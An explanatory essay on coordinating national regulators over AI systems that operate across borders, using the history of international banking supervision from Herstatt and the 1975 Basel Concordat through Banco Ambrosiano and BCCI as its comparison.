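# Coordinating many regulators over AI systems that cross borders: lessons from international banking supervision

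## Why one AI system answers to many regulators, and why banking is the comparison

International banking supervision is how national authorities share the oversight of banks that operate in more than one country. Its central body is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing group of central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions. The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. The committee writes standards but does not supervise banks itself; each country supervises them under its own law.

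Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a similar difficulty. Developers often build an AI system in one jurisdiction for customers in others, and it may cause harm in a country that had no part in building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, links weak coordination to harm that spills over borders, firms that move to escape strict rules and incompatible national standards. The report also describes drawbacks that mean more coordination is not always better: governments give up some sovereignty, try out fewer approaches and can spend a long time negotiating.

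### One service in four countries

A hypothetical case shows how one AI system can involve several countries. A company in California trains a general-purpose model and runs it in a data centre in Malaysia. A recruitment agency in Germany pays for access and uses the model to rank job applicants. One applicant, an engineer in Brazil, is turned down for a job because the model wrongly marks down foreign degrees. The Californian company is the developer, and the agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use.

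The training records, the test results and the people who could explain the fault are all in the United States, but the federal government has little formal power. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of new models without giving the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August but did not release it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. An accord gives developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. The government may have more control in practice than its formal powers suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The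 strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That bill and two rivals would let the government block dangerous models, but none of them is law.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California also requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law covers incidents on the scale of a catastrophe, or of a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so a skewed ranking of engineers would not qualify.

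Malaysian officials can visit the building that houses the machines and, with a court's backing, probably shut it down. But they would learn little there about how the model treats a Brazilian degree, and the developer could move the work to another country. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models while they run, treats such cross-border traffic as something regulators can see only by pooling their information. Banks have a similar arrangement called a "booking branch", which records business in one country while the people who run it work in another, sometimes a third country that is neither the bank's home nor the place that licensed the branch. When three countries are involved, the Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026) suggests a formal understanding among all three regulators on who is responsible for what and which information they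 will share.

Germany has the strongest legal position because European law reaches foreign firms. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers deployers in the European Union, as well as developers and deployers elsewhere if people in the Union use what their systems produce. A German authority would deal with the recruitment agency, but the detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools, start only on 2 December 2027, after a postponement reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office would deal with the Californian developer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever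 is higher.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the unit for the riskiest models small and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical talks with developers come first, and the formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough.

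Brazilian officials might hear of the harm first but would know the least about its cause. They do have some leverage over foreign developers. In January 2026, Brazilian authorities gave the American company xAI 30 days to stop its chatbot Grok from producing fake sexualised images of people. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). But blocking the model in Brazil would not help the engineer, because the ranking happens in Germany.

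Many host countries also have little AI law to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only the European Union has binding general AI law in all four areas. Japan and Kenya also address all four, but their provisions are not binding.

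### Many agencies, many countries

The Grok affair involves two coordination problems that are easy to confuse. The social network X had built the Grok chatbot into its service. By one campaign group's count, Grok generated more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, over 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

One problem is that several agencies within a jurisdiction can each handle part of the same case. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced its own on 3 February, as Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* recounts. In the European Union, the Commission proceeded against X under the EU's law on online platforms. Three weeks later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under EU privacy rules, according to Chan (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces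 EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. A consumer or security agency could easily have opened a case in either jurisdiction too. A legislature can address this problem by merging the agencies, naming one as the lead or ordering them to share files. Agencies also sometimes coordinate without being told to. Brazil's consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors issued a joint warning to xAI.

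Nobody has that authority between countries. Jahangir counted at least eight countries that had acted on Grok by late January, each under its own law. Canada widened a privacy inquiry, India warned X that it could lose legal protections, and Australia sent a request for information. Some of the regulators' work was repetitive, though a privacy regulator and a media regulator ask different questions. Both Ofcom and the European Commission set out to learn whether X had assessed the risks before it changed its service, and X could probably answer both with much the same documents. The regulators have a forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, but it has no enforcement powers, and an Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that national frameworks and limits on sharing information shape what its members can do together.

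Solving either problem leaves the other in place. A country with a single, perfectly organised AI agency would still be one of many claiming authority over the same developer. And an agreement between two countries achieves little if the agency that signs it does not hold the files. A foreign regulator looking for an American counterpart would find the federal evaluators in a centre within the Commerce Department and the reports of critical incidents in California's emergency office. The centre's staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

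### The vocabulary of home and host

Bank regulators have dealt with firms spread across countries for decades, and most of their terms also apply to AI. The home regulator is the authority in the country where a bank or AI developer is incorporated or run. A host regulator is the authority in any other country where the firm does business or has users. In the invented case, the United States is the home country and the other three are host countries.

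Home and host regulators split the supervision of a bank's foreign operation according to its legal form. A branch is an office of the foreign bank and fails if the bank fails, while a subsidiary is a separate local company that the bank owns. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, the home regulator is mainly responsible for supervising whether a branch can pay its debts, and home and host share that responsibility for a subsidiary. Where a technology company sets up offices can also determine who oversees it. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) explains that the Irish commission oversees X's handling of personal data for the EU because X has its European headquarters in Ireland. An AI developer that sells access over the internet may have neither a branch nor a subsidiary in a country where it has many users.

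Consolidated supervision means that one authority, normally the home regulator, supervises the whole group across all countries instead of leaving each office to its local regulator. *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025) gives a worked example of what goes wrong without it. A parent bank has 20 of its shareholders' money as a cushion against losses, and 90 of deposits. It lends out 100 and puts the remaining 10 into a subsidiary, which takes 90 in deposits and lends 100. A regulator who looks at each bank separately sees cushions of 20 and 10, and might add them up to 30. The group has only 20, because the subsidiary's 10 is the parent's money counted a second time. If the subsidiary loses 10, its cushion is gone and the parent's falls to 10. An AI developer that listed the same thirty-person safety team in its filings to six countries would similarly appear to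 have more safety staff than it does. Esho and colleagues acknowledge that the group total does not show where in the group the cushion sits, so a sound total can hide a weak parent.

Reliance means that a host regulator accepts the home regulator's checks in place of its own. The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) allows a host to rely entirely on the home regulator's work when approving the models a bank uses to measure risk, if the bank manages them centrally or applies them in the same way everywhere. A frontier developer that serves one model to the whole world fits that description fairly well. But under the same guidelines, a host may have good reason to refuse, for instance if the home regulator does not supervise the whole group effectively. European or Brazilian officials who wanted to rely on Washington's checks in 2026 would be relying on a voluntary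 review under an unpublished framework.

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a business so that it falls under the weakest regulator, or under none. A bank can change who supervises it without relocating, by turning a subsidiary into a branch or a branch into a subsidiary. Calzolari and co-authors (2019) show in a model that handing supervision to an international authority can reduce monitoring when banks respond in this way.

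### Neglect and duplication

Suppose that one inspection of a developer costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 30, measured in the same unit. The home country would suffer 6 of that harm and other countries 24. A home regulator that answers only to its own public compares the cost of 10 with the domestic benefit of 6 and declines to inspect, even though the inspection would have a net benefit of 20 worldwide.

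Suppose instead that five host regulators each inspect the developer and none uses another's results. Together they spend 50 to avert the same 30, because four of the five inspections add nothing.

| Who inspects | Spent on inspections | Harm that remains | Total cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (neglect) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Five host regulators, separately (duplication) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
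| One regulator, whose findings the others accept | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Duplication is worse than doing nothing, at least with these numbers, so an agreement that only pushes every regulator to act can take the world from 30 to 50. If the agreement only tells regulators not to repeat each other's work, the world can stay at 30, with five hosts waiting for a home regulator that has no reason to start. Coordination has to ensure both that someone carries out the inspection and that the others are willing to use it.

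If the 24 in harm falls evenly on the five hosts, each has only 4.8 at stake, and a host that weighed cost against its own harm, as the home regulator did, would also decline to inspect. Regulators would duplicate inspections only for some other reason, such as a statute that obliges each of them to investigate, or public anger of the kind that Grok aroused. The six countries could instead share the cost of one inspection in proportion to the harm each avoids. The home country would pay 2 to avoid 6, each host would pay 1.6 to avoid 4.8, and all six would gain. But the hosts would be paying for work they cannot observe, done by a regulator whose own country would bear only a fifth of the harm if the work were careless.

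In *Supranational Supervision*, Beck and Wagner (2016) build a formal model on the same logic. In it, a national regulator deciding whether to step in at a failing bank ignores the costs that fall abroad. They argue that before the 2008 crisis, Iceland's regulators had too little incentive to control the risk from banks with large foreign assets and deposits. A pooled supervisor, one authority that acts for several countries, takes the foreign costs into account, but it applies the same threshold for intervention to countries where a bank failure does very different amounts of damage. Pooling is therefore worthwhile when the foreign costs are large and the countries are alike.

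This tendency toward neglect does not always hold. In Beck, Todorov and Wagner's *Supervising cross-border banks* (2013), foreign loans, foreign deposits and foreign shareholders each distort a home regulator's judgement, but the distortions can cancel out in a bank with a balanced mix of them. A developer with its owners at home and most of its users abroad would seem to lack this balance.

### Why banks

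Banking is a good source of evidence because its regulators have had to work under the conditions that AI regulators now face. Large banks operate across borders, and much of what a regulator needs to know about them is secret. The Basel Committee's guidelines let a host-country regulator ask visiting inspectors from the bank's home country not to share their findings without the host's consent. AI oversight is starting to involve similar secrecy. California exempts its AI incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the bill text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*.

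Harm can also spread widely in both industries. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970 and cite an estimate that the typical crisis cost a rich country a total of about 35 percent of one year's output over three years. If thousands of services rely on one AI model, a single fault in it could affect them all. Neither industry has a global regulator.

Some writers on AI already borrow from banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes international baseline standards modelled on Basel's, a public record of each country's progress, and agreements between countries to recognise one another's checks. As a warning, it notes that banks that calculated their own risks chose flattering assumptions until the Basel Committee set a minimum for the results. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would place examiners inside AI companies by contract. It cites the New York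 clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members by agreement when the United States had no central bank.

Banking also offers half a century of arrangements that governments tried, saw fail and rewrote, a record that AI does not yet have. Readers can judge how far the lessons apply to AI only after reviewing that evidence, because a bank's losses are in money, which every regulator can count, while much of the harm from an AI system is not.

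## 1974 to 1983: Herstatt, Banco Ambrosiano and the first division of duties

Bankhaus I. D. Herstatt, of Cologne, was only the 35th-largest bank in Germany. Norman observes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* that its failure should have stayed local. But Herstatt had moved heavily into currency trading just as exchange rates began to float. That trading brought in 57 percent of its ordinary income in 1973, up from 9 percent a year earlier, according to the German government's reply to questions in parliament, *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1974). By June 1974 the known losses had reached 470 million marks. Time's *Collapse on the Rhine* gave an early estimate of 200 million dollars in losses, against only 30 million dollars of the owners' capital.

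### The closure of 26 June 1974

On Wednesday 26 June, banks that had agreed to buy dollars from Herstatt paid it marks in Germany and expected the dollars in New York later that day. Meanwhile, Herstatt's majority owner was trying to arrange a rescue with three large German banks. The talks failed in the afternoon because the three banks would not guarantee a loss whose full size nobody knew. Herstatt's home regulator, the Federal Banking Supervisory Office, then withdrew the bank's licence. German banks had finished business for the day, but it was only about 10:30 in the morning in New York, according to *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (Wriston, 2007). (Wriston, who ran Citibank at the time, misremembered the day as Friday 28 June.) Chase Manhattan, which handled Herstatt's dollar payments, stopped making them, and the dollars never arrived.

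An invented example shows why this did so much damage. Suppose a London bank had agreed to give Herstatt 25 million marks for 10 million dollars. If Herstatt had closed before either side paid, the London bank would have kept its marks and bought dollars elsewhere. If the dollar had risen 2 percent in the meantime, the bank would have lost about 200,000 dollars. But the London bank had already paid the marks, so it stood to lose the full 10 million dollars, less whatever it could recover from Herstatt. The risk that one side of a currency deal pays and the other fails before paying is called settlement risk, or "Herstatt risk". American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt icon of systemic risk* (2011) puts the cost of the failure at about 620 million dollars for banks from New York to Singapore.

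German members of parliament asked why the regulator had not waited until Sunday, when both markets were shut. The government replied that once officials knew that Herstatt's debts exceeded its assets, they had to act at once, partly to avoid claims for damages. Any delay would have let the bank take in more money and let some creditors withdraw their money before the others. This is a good argument against waiting four days until Sunday, but a weaker one against waiting a few hours.

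The government also argued, correctly, that closing a bank interrupts unfinished deals whatever the hour, but the hour affects who loses money. If the regulator had waited until New York finished its payments, some of the loss would probably have moved from foreign banks to Herstatt's other creditors, many of them German. A regulator working under German law had little reason to shift the loss that way. An order to withdraw an AI model could do similar harm if it took effect after the regulator's working day but while users abroad were in the middle of theirs.

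Foreign officials had warned Germany about Herstatt in good time, so poor communication between countries does not explain the failure. In March 1972 the Bundesbank, the German central bank, recorded a tip from Switzerland about Herstatt's large currency positions. In February 1974, when central bank governors met in Basel, foreign central bankers told the Bundesbank's president that Herstatt was trading on a very large scale. The supervisory office had heard rumours since the summer of 1973 and had questioned Herstatt's managers several times. The managers denied taking risks and pointed to an internal limit of 25 million marks.

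After the Basel warning, the office told Herstatt's own auditors to look closely at the bank's currency business. The auditors reported no losses. Their report, which showed how much of the bank's income came from currency trading, reached the office only on 18 June, eight days before the closure. This account comes from the government's defence of its officials, though it does not reflect well on them. Other countries supplied the information, and the home regulator checked it by asking the bank and its auditors.

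### How the payment freeze spread

Norman found a second, lesser-known stage of the crisis in the Bank of England's archive. New York banks paid one another through a computer network called CHIPS. During the day they often paid out money before receiving it, relying on credit from other banks. For example, three banks in a circle might each owe 100 to the next and have no cash. All three debts can clear by evening if the banks extend credit to one another, but nobody pays if each waits for its own money to arrive first.

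After Herstatt closed, the New York banks waited. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described this to other central bankers as "virtually freezing up" the clearing of payments, which ran until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days.

From 1 July, the New York Clearing House, the private association of banks that ran the network, required its members to honour every payment order but let them recall a payment the next morning if the money to cover it had not arrived. Wriston compared this to the 24 hours that a bank had to return a bad cheque. Payments started moving again, and Coombs reported only two or three recalls a day, all involving small banks.

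The remedy caused trouble abroad, because a dollar payment received on a Monday was no longer certain until Tuesday. A London bank that paid out sterling in exchange for those dollars could lose them overnight. Some continental banks tried to pass on the risk by sending sterling payments they could take back if the dollars failed to arrive, but London's clearing banks refused to accept these payments. On 16 July the chairman of the London clearing banks telexed Wriston, who chaired the New York association, to ask for an immediate return to the old rules. The Netherlands Bankers' Association protested a week later. Wriston thought the objections were mistaken, since a dollar payment could not be final until a bank in New York had booked it.

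Smaller banks in London told the Bank of England that they were struggling. Schroders needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet could trade currencies normally in Hamburg, but not in Düsseldorf or Frankfurt. By 18 July the Bank's governor had approved a discreet message that it would consider helping British banks in difficulty. Wriston later wrote that no government agency was involved in any aspect of the crisis, which is hard to reconcile with these papers.

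The recall rule's share of the damage is hard to determine, because the complaints came from banks that wanted relief and 1974 was a bad year for other reasons, including the jump in oil prices. But the sequence of events is clear. German officials followed German law and protected the creditors of a German bank, and New York bankers then protected themselves against one another. Neither group had to answer to the banks in London and Amsterdam that bore part of the cost.

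### Founding the Basel Committee

The central bank governors who created the Basel Committee in December 1974 were most worried about the turmoil in currency markets, according to Goodhart (2011), in *External and foreign exchange issues*. The committee's own history, by contrast, describes closing gaps in supervision as an important aim from the outset. The governors asked each country to send one expert on supervision and one on foreign exchange. The only specific task they gave the committee was to explore an early warning system for financial crises. The members discussed the idea at all five of their meetings in 1975 but were unwilling to build one.

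In the lecture *International co-operation in banking supervision* (Blunden, 1977), the committee's first chairman explained that a separate international reporting system would have duplicated national ones and broken the law in many countries. Blunden also ruled out a supervisor shared between countries, because governments would always treat bank supervision as a "jealously guarded national prerogative". He found it inconceivable that they would have the political will to give it up in the foreseeable future. National authorities would therefore keep watching for trouble themselves, and the committee would help their officials get to know one another well enough to pass on unconfirmed reports in confidence.

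Herstatt is a reason to doubt that this was enough, since officials had already passed on rumours about the bank and it still failed. The evidence in favour is a single case described by Blunden, the committee's own chairman. In 1976 a small group of banks centred on the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed. By his account, supervisors in four countries, who knew one another from Basel, dealt with the collapse smoothly and with little effect on markets.

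The question of how home and host regulators should share their work came from an older body, the Groupe de Contact. This informal group of bank supervisors from the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, had met since 1972. According to *International Banking* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, each country sent one senior supervisor, without assistants, and the members met about three times a year to compare notes on particular problem banks.

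Using biographies and archives, Drach (2018) established in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* that at least seven people served on both bodies at some point. This overlap probably helped bring the home and host question to Basel. Drach also found that the Basel Committee began as a kind of club whose members wanted to exchange ideas and information and did not intend to harmonise their countries' rules.

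### The Concordat of 1975

On 26 September 1975 the committee completed a short paper, later known as the Concordat, on who should supervise a bank's foreign offices. Its basic aim was that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. The paper was soft law, and the committee kept it from the public until March 1981. The conference papers in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981) include the full text.

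The committee divided the work by type of office and by type of risk. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. It is liquid if it has enough cash to make each payment when it falls due. A solvent bank can still run out of cash if its loans won't be repaid for years and depositors want their money back today.

| Type of office | Who supervises solvency | Who supervises liquidity |
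|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home regulator | Host regulator first, but the home regulator also has an interest |
| Subsidiary | Host regulator first, while the home regulator allows for the parent bank's exposure | Host regulator first, while the home regulator may need to allow for any support the parent has promised |
| Joint venture (a local bank controlled by two or more parents, mostly foreign) | As for a subsidiary | As for a subsidiary |

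Nobody can judge the solvency of a branch without looking at the whole bank, but a host regulator can treat a subsidiary much like any other local bank. Because a joint venture may have parents in several countries, the committee saw no practical alternative to supervision by the host. Host regulators had primary responsibility for liquidity in every type of office, because banks manage their cash under local rules and only local officials can monitor it continuously.

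The home regulator's role with subsidiaries depended on what the committee called "moral commitments". A parent bank could often legally abandon a failing subsidiary, but its reputation might suffer badly. After the Bank of England set new requirements in late 1974, German banks issued "letters of comfort" promising to support their foreign subsidiaries. Kemmerer (2023), in *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains*, reports that a senior Deutsche Bank executive described the letters as purely moral commitments with no direct effect on the balance sheet. A home regulator therefore had to allow for a liability that did not appear in the accounts.

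The home regulator also needed information from abroad. The committee suggested that host regulators pass on the reports they received from foreign banks, let the home regulator inspect the banks' local offices, or inspect them on its behalf. Bank secrecy laws often made this impossible, and the committee could only encourage governments to change them.

A dispute between Germany and Luxembourg, which Kemmerer reconstructs from archives, shows how little information a home regulator could obtain. In 1972 the Bundesbank ordered the Luxembourg subsidiaries of German banks to send it monthly balance sheets. Luxembourg's banking commissioner offered only their combined totals and later cited bank secrecy. Under a compromise in April 1973, the subsidiaries sent detailed figures to their parent banks, which passed them to the Bundesbank. But the figures covered only business between residents of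 the two countries, so a loan from a Luxembourg subsidiary to an American company outside Germany did not appear. The Bundesbank wanted the data mainly to control the German money supply, and checking whether the loans were safe was a minor concern.

The committee also knew that the Concordat might leave some companies unsupervised. It warned that a home regulator might class a foreign office as a bank when the host regulator did not, and that some countries might not supervise foreign banks at all. It did not tell regulators what to do in such cases.

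### Banco Ambrosiano's holding company

In 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed, along with its Luxembourg subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. Under the Concordat, Luxembourg was mainly responsible for supervising the solvency of foreign banks' subsidiaries on its territory. But this subsidiary was technically a holding company, and neither Luxembourg nor Italy supervised it as a bank. GAO reports that neither government accepted responsibility for it.

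Consolidated supervision was meant to prevent this. Under it, Italian officials would have examined everything the bank owned, however it was legally classified. In June 1979 the president of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, had written to supervisors on behalf of the central bank governors to urge its adoption. The European Commission then proposed making it compulsory. The Commission's explanatory notes, in the 1981 conference papers that Ente Luigi Einaudi assembled, list Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg as the four member states with no provision for consolidated supervision. Regulators had therefore agreed on the right principle before Banco Ambrosiano failed, but its home and host countries, Italy and Luxembourg, had not put it into law.

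AI laws that impose duties only on developers and deployers could leave a similar gap, because a corporate group might place the rights to its model in a company that neither develops nor deploys models.

### What the 1983 revision changed

According to GAO, regulators had been reluctant to reopen the Concordat, but the Ambrosiano case helped change their minds. The Basel Committee's new version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), made consolidated supervision a general principle. It also made home regulators jointly responsible with host regulators for the solvency of subsidiaries. Host regulators kept all their existing duties, and each side had to tell the other about serious problems.

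The committee dealt with holding companies directly. If a bank owned a holding company that owned other businesses, the bank's home regulator had to make sure that someone supervised all of them adequately. Otherwise it should not let the bank operate the holding company. This would have covered Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. The rule was looser for a group with a holding company at the top and separate banks in several countries below it. The regulators of those banks were to "endeavour to coordinate" their work, with no one in charge.

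The revision also set out what regulators should do if they did not trust each other's supervision. A home regulator that found the host's supervision inadequate should extend its own supervision to the foreign office as far as it could. If that was not enough, it should be prepared to discourage the bank from keeping the office open. A host regulator that found the home regulator's supervision inadequate should discourage or prohibit the bank from operating in its country, or attach conditions. A Basel Committee paper from March 1983 gives the example of requiring the local office to be fully independent of its parent, an early form of ring-fencing. If the home country had no supervision, the host should keep the bank out where the law allowed.

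Applying these rules was awkward because a regulator first had to decide that a foreign colleague was doing a poor job. Supervisors told GAO that an agency could look strong from its country's laws and organisation charts but be ineffective in practice. Judging a foreign agency to be inadequate could cause diplomatic trouble, and some supervisors believed that their own laws did not let them reject a foreign bank for being poorly supervised.

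The committee could have helped by defining adequate supervision, but several members thought this would exceed its authority or infringe national sovereignty. It did not issue minimum standards until 1992. In the meantime, it offered to circulate questionnaires in which countries described their own systems. GAO's reviewers saw only the documents American agencies gave them, so they may have missed some of the committee's work. Their account of these difficulties is still good evidence, because it comes from the officials who had to make the judgements.

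The revised Concordat had no legal force either. Supervisors from about 75 countries outside the Group of Ten endorsed it in Rome in September 1984, according to the Basel Committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990). An American member of the committee told GAO that some of these supervisors had reservations. The EEC went further with a 1983 directive that required its member states, by 1 July 1985, to supervise banks on a consolidated basis and to remove legal barriers to the necessary exchange of information.

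The committee left open who should rescue a foreign office that ran out of money. It stated that the revised Concordat did not cover central banks' role as lenders of last resort, which is to make emergency loans to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. The central bank governors had issued a statement on such support in September 1974, but they did not all read it the same way. Blunden described it as an agreement that central banks had a duty to support their own countries' banks in international markets. According to Kemmerer, Bundesbank officials saw in it no promise to save any individual bank and rejected ultimate responsibility for German-owned banks abroad. A host regulator could therefore know who supervised a subsidiary without knowing who would pay if it failed.

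### Twenty-eight years to cure settlement risk

Neither version of the Concordat solved the problem that had hurt Herstatt's trading partners. The eventual solution, called payment versus payment, uses an intermediary that completes a currency deal only if both sides pay. With this arrangement, the London bank in the invented example would have kept its 25 million marks when Herstatt's dollars failed to arrive. CLS Bank began to provide this service in 2002, 28 years after Herstatt closed.

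Bankers and officials remembered Herstatt well throughout that time. Schenk (2026), in *Forgotten and remembered nightmares Herstatt Risk in the global payments system*, attributes the delay to technical and jurisdictional obstacles that private banks could not overcome on their own, and to central bankers' trouble coordinating with one another. New York moved somewhat faster with its own network, CHIPS. Wriston writes that by January 1997 CHIPS had procedures to complete its payments even if its two largest participants failed at the same time.

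Payment versus payment does not stop banks from holding back payments when they are afraid, as they did in New York in 1974. Norman points to delays in Britain's most important payment system in October 2008, just before the government rescued two large banks. The rescue arguably kept the delays from threatening the whole system. Norman expects similar delays if a large bank fails without a rescue.

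The lesson of Herstatt's failure is to complete both sides of a cross-border deal together or not at all, so that a regulator can close a bank without leaving foreign parties who have paid their side and received nothing. The failure also led regulators to agree in advance who supervises each foreign office. Banco Ambrosiano's collapse showed that this division of duties has to cover every company a bank controls, including those that no country classes as a bank. The 1983 revision of the agreement added that regulators who find another country's supervision inadequate should supervise the bank themselves or restrict its business.

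## 1985 to 1997: BCCI and the duty to supervise the whole bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated for nineteen years without any regulator supervising the whole bank. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972 with money from Middle Eastern investors and Bank of America. It grew to about 20 billion dollars in assets and had offices in 69 countries, according to *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, testimony to Congress by Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, three senior officials of the US central bank. That made it only about the 200th-largest bank in the world. Regulators closed it on 5 July 1991, after auditors reported what Britain's finance minister later called the largest fraud in banking history.

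### Two charters and a head office somewhere else

BCCI's parent was a holding company in Luxembourg. It owned two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg with 47 branches and one chartered in the Cayman Islands with 63. Other companies in the group ran another 255 offices. These counts come from *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study for supervisors from the Bank for International Settlements. BCCI's managers ran the entire group from London. Until 1987 one accounting firm audited the Luxembourg bank and another, Price Waterhouse, audited the Cayman one, so neither firm saw the whole group.

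*The Regulators*, a chapter of Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown's 1992 report to the US Senate on BCCI, argues that Abedi built the group this way to avoid regulation. Each authority had a reason to regard BCCI as another authority's responsibility.

| Place | What BCCI had there | Why the authority did not supervise the group |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | The holding company and one main bank | The law did not cover holding companies, and 98 percent of the group's business was elsewhere |
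| Cayman Islands | The other main bank | The islands attracted banks by asking little of them |
| Britain | The working head office and 45 branches by 1977 | The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank, with Luxembourg and the Caymans in the lead |
| United States | Small offices that could not take deposits from residents | The states licensed the offices, and the Federal Reserve had a secondary role |

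The Basel Committee's revised Concordat of 1983 had a looser rule for groups with a holding company at the top. *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI* (Laifer, 1992) identifies this rule as the gap in supervision that BCCI fell into. Abedi, BCCI's founder, cannot have designed the group around the rule, because the group's structure dates from the 1970s. The rule happened to fit BCCI, which the committee's members already distrusted when they wrote it.

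The split also made it easier to hide a crime. In November 1980 a group of Middle Eastern investors applied to the Federal Reserve to buy an American banking group, later renamed First American. The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI, which was advising the investors, was the real buyer. Officials held a hearing, collected the investors' financial statements and bank references, and asked the CIA and two government departments about them. They found nothing damaging, and the Federal Reserve approved the purchase in August 1981.

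BCCI had in fact lent money to many of the investors. Under secret side agreements, they did not have to repay it, and BCCI could sell the shares and keep the profit. American examiners could read the shareholder register, which listed the investors as the owners, but BCCI's most senior managers kept the loan files outside the United States. Anyone with both the register and the files could have seen that BCCI owned First American, and that loans it counted as assets would never be repaid. Even a supervisor with access to the whole group might not have found the files, since the managers apparently hid them from BCCI's own auditors too.

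### The lead role that nobody wanted

One regulator had kept BCCI out without proof of fraud. In the mid-1970s John Heimann, then New York State's bank regulator, looked into an application to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. He found that BCCI had two auditors but no central regulator and no accounts for the whole group. He concluded that nobody could establish BCCI's true condition, and stopped the application.

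The Bank of England had similar doubts but acted on them only in part. In 1978 it stopped BCCI from opening more British branches, and in 1980 it denied BCCI full bank status but let it take deposits. The British banking law of 1979 allowed the Bank to accept a foreign authority's approval of a bank, so it relied on BCCI's home regulator, which had no means of supervising BCCI.

In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that the Bank of England make BCCI put its British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank lead regulator in Luxembourg's place. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told Parliament: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." This makes some sense, because a regulator that takes responsibility for a bank it cannot properly examine gives depositors false comfort, but by the same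 reasoning the Bank should not have let BCCI take deposits.

That December, examiners from the Bank spent a week at BCCI's treasury, the department that invested the group's money. One of them reported in a memorandum that the real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street, London, and that the Bank was in effect BCCI's main supervisor. The memorandum proposed giving BCCI's branches full British status if BCCI moved its central staff out of the building.

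BCCI's treasury moved to Abu Dhabi soon after its losses had nearly wiped out BCCI's capital. *The Regulators* criticises the Bank of England for not objecting. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that the Bank had insisted on the move, and cited this as evidence of its firmness (Hansard, 1992). On either account, the move took the most dangerous part of the business away from the only regulator that had recently inspected it.

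### The college of supervisors

Luxembourg next proposed a supervisory college, a standing group of the regulators of one multinational firm. BCCI's regulators formed one in 1987 and first met in April 1988. Luxembourg and Britain were its leading members, and Spain and Switzerland also took part. Luxembourg's officials admitted that a college was second best to having one authority supervise all of BCCI, but no other authority would accept that role.

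Four BCCI managers and three partners of Price Waterhouse, by then the auditor of the whole group, attended the first meeting. The regulators discussed BCCI's largest loans, including those to First American's shareholders. Lord Justice Bingham, who led Britain's official inquiry, found that they did not examine the loans in detail or ask how and when BCCI would reduce them.

They also considered inviting Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and perhaps the United States and some Middle Eastern authorities. Swaleh Naqvi, who became BCCI's chief executive, objected that such a large college would be unmanageable and that BCCI would prefer a single supervisor for the whole group. This was good advice, though he gave it for a bad reason. The Federal Reserve had approved the First American purchase on the understanding that BCCI was not financing it. The officials who attended saw only some large and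 doubtful loans, which an American official would have recognised as evidence that BCCI was financing the purchase.

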